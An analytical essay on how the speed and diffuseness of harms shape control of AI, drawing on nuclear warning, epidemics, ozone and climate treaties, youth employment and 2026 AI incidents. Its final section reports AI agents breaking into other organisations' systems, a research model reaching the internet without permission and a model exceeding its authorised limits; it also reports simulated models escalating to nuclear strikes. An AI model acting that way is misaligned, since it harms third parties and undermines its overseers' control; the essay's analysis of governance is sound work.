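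The main evidence is a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran. In the scenario, the United States could win without a nuclear strike, but striking a city would end the war sooner and prevent further American deaths. Among respondents who read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent supported it, compared with 27.6 per cent of those who read that it would kill 2 million. When respondents later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for some kind of nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent, apparently because killing 100,000 people now looked moderate.

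Slovic and Lin infer that more accurate AI would not be enough, since people can have correct casualty figures and still give them too little weight. The survey supports this, but it doesn't show that AI makes decisions worse, because the respondents had no AI, no deadline and no responsibility for the result. For that claim, Slovic and Lin rely on a hypothetical exercise in which AI correctly detects moving missile launchers and a worried official misinterprets the movement.

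An incident in spring 2026 is closer to what they fear. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had given a chatbot classified intelligence and details of the ship's cargo. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to write the report. Aircraft were in the air and service members were preparing to board the ship when officials took a closer look, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The story depends on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. If the story is accurate, a human check caught the error only just before the operation began.

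Short deadlines may also change how AI systems behave. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival states in simulated crises. One of them, GPT-5.2, was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced an explicit deadline, according to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*. No government is known to let a model order a nuclear strike. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, raises a more realistic worry. He expects military planners to have stronger reasons to rely on AI when they have very little time, which is also when they are least able to check it.

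Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states. The agreement would not prevent the problem Slovic and Lin describe, which arises before the launch decision, when officers collect and interpret information. The commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was integral to analysing his command's data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

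AI could still improve early warning of nuclear attack if militaries implement it properly, with ways for people to override it and slow things down, according to an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. If AI cut the time needed to assess an attack from four minutes to one, the president would have three more minutes to think, provided nobody used them to demand a faster answer. But Chatham House points out that peacetime data differ from data in a crisis, so a system that works well day to day may fail when it is most needed.

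### Thirty unnoticed days

A pathogen gives people more time than a missile, but delay becomes more costly every day. If an outbreak starts with one case and the number doubles every $d$ days, then after $t$ days it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

An outbreak that doubles every three days grows 1,024-fold if it goes unnoticed for 30 days. Finding it a week earlier would mean about a fifth as many cases at detection.

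Health workers lose control of an outbreak when there are more cases than they can isolate and trace, though there is no fixed moment at which it becomes irreversible. If cases double every three days, a health service that can handle 1,000 cases at once has about 30 days from the first infection. Ten times the staff would give it only ten more days, while lengthening the doubling time to six days would give it 30 more. Early detection and measures that slow transmission therefore help more than a large increase in the capacity to trace cases.

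The West African Ebola epidemic shows how long detection can take. The first known patient, a small boy in a village in Guinea, fell ill in December 2013. Laboratories identified Ebola about twelve weeks later, in March 2014, and the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. More than 28,000 people caught the disease and over 11,000 died. Ebola spread slowly, with cases doubling roughly every two to four weeks. A disease that doubled every three days could have doubled 28 times in the twelve weeks before identification, enough in principle to turn one case into 268 million.

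Public health officials have since proposed a target called 7-1-7, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it, and seven more to complete the first response. A 2023 study by Bochner and colleagues examined 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in five countries. Just over half met the target for detection, and 27 per cent met all three. Even within the 15 days allowed, an outbreak that doubles every three days would grow 32-fold.

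Sewage can reveal an infection before doctors see it. In 2013 Israeli laboratories found wild poliovirus in routine sewage samples, although nobody had been paralysed. The government gave oral vaccine to roughly a million children, and no paralysis followed. Polio suits this method unusually well because most infected people have no symptoms but still shed the virus. Sewage gave less warning of COVID-19. In New Haven in 2020, Peccia and colleagues found that the amount of virus in sewage sludge rose and fell one to four days before hospital admissions did. If cases double every three days, acting on four days' warning would cut their number to about 40 per cent of what it would otherwise have been.

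Both of those tests looked for a virus that scientists already knew. To find a new one, laboratories would have to sequence much of the genetic material in a sample and notice something suspicious. That costs more, and it is harder while few people are infected. Someone would then have to act on the result. The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete large trials received authorisation in December 2020, almost eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. This was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but until then countries had to rely on slowing the spread.

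### Three speeds of AI

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* claims that AI governance must work at "software speed" and that treaties may be too slow. It offers no data for this and treats several different speeds as one.

A program can act far too fast for people to supervise or approve each action. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American broker, lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software was simple by today's standards, and its operators were watching the market. People can instead set limits on such a system beforehand or build in an automatic brake.

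AI models can also be copied quickly. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. Programs that copy themselves can spread much faster. The Slammer worm of January 2003 at first doubled the number of computers it had infected about every 8.5 seconds, and it reached 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. A large AI model could not spread like this today, because it needs expensive chips to run.

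AI capabilities grow over months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that leading models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. This growth is slower than the spread of a computer worm but fast for a legislature to keep up with. Task length doesn't measure harm, however. The Modern War Institute's article notes that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread through an economy. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, an article from a Stanford security centre, also argues against comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. Some of AI's harms may build up over years.

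### Whether laws can keep up

The first atomic explosion was in July 1945. The treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere came 18 years later, the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years later, and the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles almost 27 years later. Politics caused much of the delay. After five years of intermittent talks on a test ban, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text of the 1963 treaty in less than two weeks.

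The European Union's AI Act has moved faster. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. While it was still in draft, the release of ChatGPT led legislators to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had hardly considered. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the first of them to December 2027, 80 months after the proposal. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, as METR estimates, it would grow more than 2,000-fold over those 80 months.

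Nuclear weapons also changed enormously before governments agreed on limits. The largest bomb in 1961 was about 2,500 times as powerful as the first one in 1945, though explosive yield and task length are too different to compare closely. Higher yields did not make the 1963 treaty outdated, because it banned explosions in certain places, whatever their size. A rule that depends on a technical measure goes out of date more quickly. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, but it lets the Commission change this number without a new law.

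Legislators can also give a regulator powers in advance. In March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second crash, without needing a new law. But the first crash had happened more than four months earlier, so having the power did not ensure its timely use. For frontier AI, a developer's lead over open-weight models may be only about four months by Epoch AI's measure. A government that starts drafting a law when it learns of a dangerous capability will almost certainly be too late to keep that capability scarce, but a regulator that can already delay a release might act in time.

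### Faster defence

Defenders can also use automatic systems to respond quickly. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes. An automatic mechanism stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. No official could have made that decision in time. Similarly, software can disconnect a computer that behaves strangely or suspend an AI agent that exceeds its permissions.

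These automatic responses are acceptable because people can undo them. If the exchange stops trading for no good reason, it loses a few seconds of business. Similarly, in 1980 the American military had bomber crews start their engines, which protected the aircraft without committing anyone to an attack. Launching a missile automatically would also save time, but a false alarm would then do enormous harm.

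AI can also shorten the time it takes to repair software. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, and repaired 43 of them. They took 45 minutes per task on average. The flaws were artificial, and attackers can use similar tools to find real ones. A repair protects only the computers whose owners install it. The Slammer worm spread even though Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier for the flaw it exploited.

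## Harm that is spread thinly or builds slowly

Unlike a missile warning, which forces officials to decide within minutes, some dangers never force a decision, because the harm builds up over decades or is very small for each victim.

Suppose a producer can earn an extra $20 million by doing something that costs ten million other people $10 each. The victims lose $100 million, five times what the producer gains. But no victim has reason to spend more than $10 opposing it, and even that makes sense only if the $10 would change the outcome. The producer has reason to spend almost $20 million on lawyers and lobbyists. A $1 million campaign would cost each victim just 10 cents, but somebody would have to find ten million people and persuade them to pay, and each could refuse and let the others pay.

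The US still has a sugar programme that spreads its cost thinly across the population. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that the programme's import limits and price supports cost users of sweeteners $1.4 billion a year, or between $5 and $6 per American. About 1 per cent of the sugar farms received 42 per cent of the growers' benefits.

One remedy is to give somebody a large personal interest in stopping the harm. In a class action, a lawyer sues on behalf of all the victims and takes a share of the damages. If the damages are $100 million and the lawyer's share is a quarter, the lawyer receives $25 million, which is more than the producer stood to gain. But the lawyer has to prove that the producer caused the loss.

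### Deaths that look like other deaths

Proof is often hardest to find when harm is diffuse. In a population of ten million where 20,000 people die of cancer every year, a pollutant might cause another 1,000 deaths. If the cancers look alike, the chance that the pollutant caused any particular death is 1,000 in 21,000, or about 5 per cent. A civil court usually requires proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so every family would lose its case even though the pollutant had killed 1,000 people. Families who suspected that fallout had caused a child's leukaemia faced the same difficulty.

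A regulator can act on the total without knowing who the victims are. In this example, chance alone would rarely move the yearly number of deaths by more than 300, so an extra 1,000 would stand out if nothing else changed. But ageing and smoking can also change cancer deaths by 5 per cent, and the polluter can blame the extra deaths on them.

The case for action weakens further when the harm is delayed. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a loss of $100 million in 50 years is worth $8.7 million today. A government that discounts the future at that rate would let the producer keep its $20 million, even if it knew exactly who would suffer.

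### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that applies especially to slow harms. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a fairly good example of this kind of harm. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound made engines run more smoothly. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the manufacturers suspended sales. A government committee then found no good reason to ban leaded petrol, provided that factories handled the additive more carefully. Sales resumed, and oil companies and carmakers designed their products around leaded petrol for half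 a century. The United States began to cut the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent.

Some doctors had warned in the 1920s that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public, so ignorance was only part of the problem. Officials responded to the workers' deaths, which were sudden and had an obvious cause, but they had no measurements of what small doses did to everyone else.

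Collingridge advised favoring technologies that are still easy to change if they turn out to be harmful. By that standard, publishing an AI model's parameters is risky.

### The ozone layer

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. They replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions that destroy ozone also regenerate the chlorine. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes skin cancer, but no patient could trace a tumour to a particular use of CFCs.

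In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Scientists had not yet confirmed what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research flights through it that month produced the strongest evidence that chlorine from CFCs was the cause, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Governments then strengthened the treaty, and industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

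Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls. A 2022 UN assessment projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

Someone did violate the ban on CFCs, and in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of them had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. A six-year delay in detection would be far too long for a missile or a fast epidemic, but here it probably set back the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly, because the harm builds slowly.

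### Why climate change has been harder

The warming caused by carbon dioxide is also a diffuse harm, but governments have had much less success in limiting it.

| | Ozone loss | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | One company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs | 90 companies and state producers account for 63 per cent of industrial emissions from 1751 to 2010; the largest private one, Chevron, for 3.5 per cent |
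| Substitutes | Industry found them for most uses within about ten years | Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy |
| Evidence | Prediction in 1974, Antarctic hole in 1985, strong evidence of the cause by 1988 | Good estimates of future warming by 1979, signs of human influence by 1995 |
| Agreements | Binding cuts from 1987 | A general treaty in 1992, binding cuts for some rich countries in 1997, targets that each country sets for itself in 2015 |
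| Result | CFC production has almost ended | Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024 |

In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of the costs and benefits of the two main treaties for the United States. The Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Many later studies estimated greater damage from warming, but on the figures available at the time, the United States had a reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did, and little selfish reason to join Kyoto.

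Ozone loss was diffuse and was still controlled, so diffuse harm does not make control impossible. The comparison cannot show which of the number of producers, the cost of substitutes and the clarity of the evidence explains the difference in outcome, because all three made ozone loss easier to control.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when the case against them still rested largely on predictions, but allowed them in refrigerators for many more years. The chemicals, manufacturers and harm were the same, but only spray cans had cheap substitutes for CFCs. It also helped that consumers could easily boycott spray deodorants.

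The other comparison involves hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs. They don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut them by more than 80 per cent over about three decades. Clearer evidence cannot explain why governments agreed to such deep cuts, because the warming from hydrofluorocarbons is as diffuse as the warming from carbon dioxide, and scientists understand both well. But hydrofluorocarbons have fewer producers than fossil fuels and are easier to replace.

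The availability of substitutes therefore has the best support as a separate cause. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of producers, and having few producers may both help and hinder control. DuPont was easy to bargain with, and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its sales. But large producers are also the hardest opponents for widely scattered victims to match, and DuPont led the industry's resistance to regulation for years. It began to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements.

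### AI harms that add up

Much of the concern about AI involves sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk. Both could end in human extinction or permanent collapse. In the decisive version, an AI system far more capable than people causes the catastrophe abruptly while pursuing a badly chosen goal. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over time, until some shock destroys a society that could once have withstood it.

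Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments can no longer cooperate well enough to recover.

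Small changes could add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose a shock causes collapse only if five separate safeguards all fail, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of collapse is $0.1^5$, or 0.001 per cent. If AI raises each safeguard's chance of failing to 30 per cent, the chance of collapse becomes $0.3^5$, or about 0.24 per cent. Tripling each safeguard's chance of failing therefore makes collapse 243 times as likely. A regulator who watches only one safeguard would badly underestimate the increase in the risk of collapse.

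Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control for decisive risk, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risk, she recommends many bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Having few decision-makers would help less with accumulative risk, because no single decision causes the harm. The monitors would also need to know what to measure. Scientists could measure CFCs in the air, but nobody has an equally good measure of how close a political system is to breaking down.

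Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that the modern world is far more interconnected. She cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

### Losing influence gradually

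*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a related danger that needs no final shock. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to act on what people want. AI could also produce much of the culture that shapes people's opinions, and run a state that was efficient but no longer answered to its citizens. The paper argues that ordinary incentives could bring this about without a hostile AI or any single transformative advance.

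Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments often depend less on taxing citizens and are often less accountable to them, but they still need human officials and police.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one economic route to catastrophe, in which AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford basic necessities. No single system or event causes this harm, so much of the remedy the paper proposes is to manage how society adopts AI and make sure that people's needs are met.

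The main objection to the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to form movements, demand new laws and refuse to use some systems. He also expects upheaval before very powerful AI arrives, caused by the belief that it is coming, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank.

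This criticism is partly right, but it overstates what Kasirzadeh's account leaves out. She describes citizens resisting surveillance, though in her example their resistance leads governments to watch them more closely, and she allows for temporary recoveries. Opposition can also fail, or turn into conflict that weakens institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that people resist by using the same influence they stand to lose. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Workers whom AI could later replace can still strike now, but may not yet see a reason to. If this is right, Collingridge's dilemma is particularly severe here, because people would also lose their power to act while waiting for clear evidence. Voting depends less directly on people's economic value, so the argument is stronger for workplaces than for well-established democracies.

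### Nuclear winter as a comparison

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack propose nuclear winter as a better comparison for AI than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the cooling that could ruin harvests around the world if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. A 2022 study estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, though scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to cause such cooling.

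Their essay describes AI as a disruption whose effects spread through global systems in uncertain ways. They argue that this has already begun, with disinformation, polarising algorithms and synthetic media. They also worry that comparing AI to nuclear war encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that drove some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race.

Comparing polarisation to a nuclear winter helps explain how the harm spreads but is misleading about how it starts. A nuclear winter follows a war that a few leaders begin, so preventing the war prevents the winter, whereas polarisation has no equivalent event to prevent.

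It is also hard to show that algorithms cause polarisation. In late 2020, researchers working with Meta gave a random sample of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual algorithmic one. They found no significant effect on polarisation. Algorithms might still polarise a country by changing what politicians and newspapers choose to publish, which would affect users of both feeds equally.

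### Young workers and a disputed cause

The American job market offers a more precisely measured example of the same difficulty in attributing harm, though the harm is not catastrophic. Fewer young people are finding certain jobs, and there is dispute over whether AI is responsible.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a large payroll company, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others ($0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$).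 The paper found no comparable gap among older workers and no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. That makes the harm unusually hard to see, since a graduate who receives no offer cannot tell whether the job would have existed without AI.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose remote work as the main explanation for the fall in junior hiring. New employees learn more slowly when colleagues are at home, and supervising them takes more effort, so firms may prefer experienced people. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work both predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were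 junior. When they put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but AI's effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing partly supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, report that remote work explains the fall better in Lambert and Schindler's data, but note that the two possible causes overlap closely.

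Lambert and Schindler report a correlation of 0.77 between the two measures. Software developers rank high on both and electricians low on both, so researchers learn most from occupations where the two differ. With a correlation this strong, they need roughly two and a half times as much data to estimate each effect as precisely as they could if the measures were uncorrelated ($1/(1-0.77^2) \approx 2.5$).

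Receptionists and bank tellers are a useful case because AI could do much of their work, but they can't easily do it from home. In their full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed young workers also fell behind in jobs of this kind. They compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations and controlled for other possible explanations.

| What the calculation takes into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
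|---|---|
| AI exposure only | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| Remote work, degrees and interest rates | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Remote work makes little difference in these data, but education halves the gap. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may be part of how AI affects hiring, because language models are especially good at the textbook knowledge that a degree provides. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as the payroll records allowed, and still found an effect of AI exposure. They conclude that the two teams disagree mainly because their data differ, though the teams also defined junior workers differently.

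The payroll records may exaggerate the problem. From 2022 to 2024 they show a gap of about 13 points between the most and least exposed jobs, while a large government survey shows a gap of about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. But the gap in the payroll records has kept growing since then, and it is widest where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. Remote work alone would not obviously produce that pattern. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but the 19 per cent figure is not an estimate of AI's effect, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it is.

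The two causes may be connected. Steele and Cruz cite evidence that firms that shifted more towards remote work during the pandemic later mentioned AI more often in job advertisements, perhaps because they had already written down procedures that new staff used to learn in person.

The right response depends on the cause. If remote work is mainly responsible, firms could bring new staff into the office more often and train managers to supervise them. If AI is the cause, Lambert and Schindler think more drastic policies would be necessary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the divergence in August 2025, when the gap was 15 per cent. Economists still have not settled the cause, and the gap has since grown by another four percentage points.

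## What followed the AI incidents of 2026

Economists still disagree about whether AI has cost young people jobs. The cause of several AI incidents in 2026 was much clearer, because developers admitted that their own agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had got into other organisations' systems. These incidents are a useful test of the claim that having few decision-makers and visible damage is enough to bring a danger under control. A handful of companies ran the agents, some of the damage became public, and there is a dated record of what companies and governments did next. If the claim is right, that record should show some sign of control.

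### How long the incidents took to come to light

In tests dating back to April, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer and that a research model had gained limited access to the internet in September.

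The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, and reports by Fortune, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India, all from 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | Who knew, and when | When the public learned |
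|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | During tests going back to April | Anthropic, by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | Australian government, 10 September | September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July | 16 July, though not yet who was responsible |
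| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | OpenAI, by 25 September | By 25 September |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | OpenAI, apparently the same day | By 25 September |

Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended. Four days later, within nine days of the attack's start, OpenAI traced it to its own agents. That was too late to stop the attack, but it was quick compared with the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, where outsiders took more than ten years to establish the source. However, this depended on OpenAI's willingness to investigate itself and admit what it found.

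The Australian government learned about the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. OpenAI may have taken some of that time to notice the incident and some to tell anyone. Better monitoring would shorten the time it takes to notice an incident, and a legal duty to report incidents would shorten the time it takes to disclose one.

The September incident may not show that detection improved, even though OpenAI apparently noticed it at once. Quickly detected incidents become known first, so a list that ends in September leaves out any September incident that nobody had yet noticed. If news of one had taken as long to reach the government concerned as news of the Medicare incident did, it would not have arrived until 13 December. A company can also notice that a model has escaped from a training run it is watching more easily than it can find an old break-in at another organisation.

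Most of the affected organisations remain unnamed. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in in September, and Google and Meta have also reported that their models left test environments and reached the internet without permission. The damage is therefore only partly visible, since people outside the companies know it happened but have little idea how much there was.

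### The companies' pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. The pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity tests involving outside systems and had paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

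These pauses did not delay new models for long. On 3 September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber abilities.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models and also restricting its own use of them. The Associated Press linked the pause to the probing of government websites, while the Press Trust of India linked it to the research model that reached the internet on 20 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* says the pause began on 20 September and ended on 1 October, which fits the second account better.

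Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, by Epoch AI's measure, and eleven days is about 9 per cent of that gap. Rival closed developers may be closer behind, but a leading company probably still loses little of its lead in a pause this short. The company also benefits directly from pausing, because an agent that breaks into other organisations can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. In the repeated game described earlier, a party restrains itself without any agreement if it loses less by doing so than its own share of the benefit. Both pauses may have met this condition. If so, they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a six-month pause.

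OpenAI's decision to shelve the next version of Astra is stronger evidence, because giving up a planned product is a bigger sacrifice than delaying some training. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company had planned to release the model in October, but in tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

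### Calls for a slower pace

The heads of the companies also debated whether the industry should slow down. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate with one another on how fast to advance, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else did. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

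The step that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted does not require either of them to slow down, as one would expect if each doubts that the others would keep a promise to do so. Kluth argues that companies and governments alike have to assume that their rivals could cheat, so it may be safer to keep racing. Evaluators inside the companies could reduce that problem. If they would notice a secret training run within days, a company would gain less by breaking its promise, and coordination would be easier to sustain.

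On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. Like Schelling's hockey players, a company can, without contradicting itself, ask for a rule that it will not follow alone. It might also prefer a single national rule to a different one in each state.

On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the general slowdown others had called for wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can decide for itself when to delay a model.

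Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back on its own, but Zuckerberg's approach works only if every company does so when it matters. If each of five developers independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back a dangerous model, the chance that all five do so is about 33 per cent ($0.8^5$). Coordination could raise this figure, unless the companies copied the judgement of the least cautious one.

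Gibbons compares these few executives with a president who can launch nuclear weapons alone, because each personally makes very consequential decisions. This allowed them to act quickly, and it also allows each of them to end a pause without anyone else's agreement.

### What governments did

Governments responded more slowly, and mostly without new rules. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Around the same time, President Trump rejected new limits on AI. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Kluth quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Kluth adds that China also has a reason not to slow down, because it is slightly behind and would lose the chance to catch up.

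On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reports that on the same day he promised never to "stifle" AI. The accord is consistent with that promise because it asks companies to police themselves. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

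The United States had also reached an understanding with China, which it announced on 25 September. The two governments would have a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement committed both governments to talk but set no limits on what either could develop.

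The incident channel could be useful in the same way as the nuclear hotline. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government system, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But Washington could do this only after the company had discovered the break-in and reported it. The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare incident for 84 days.

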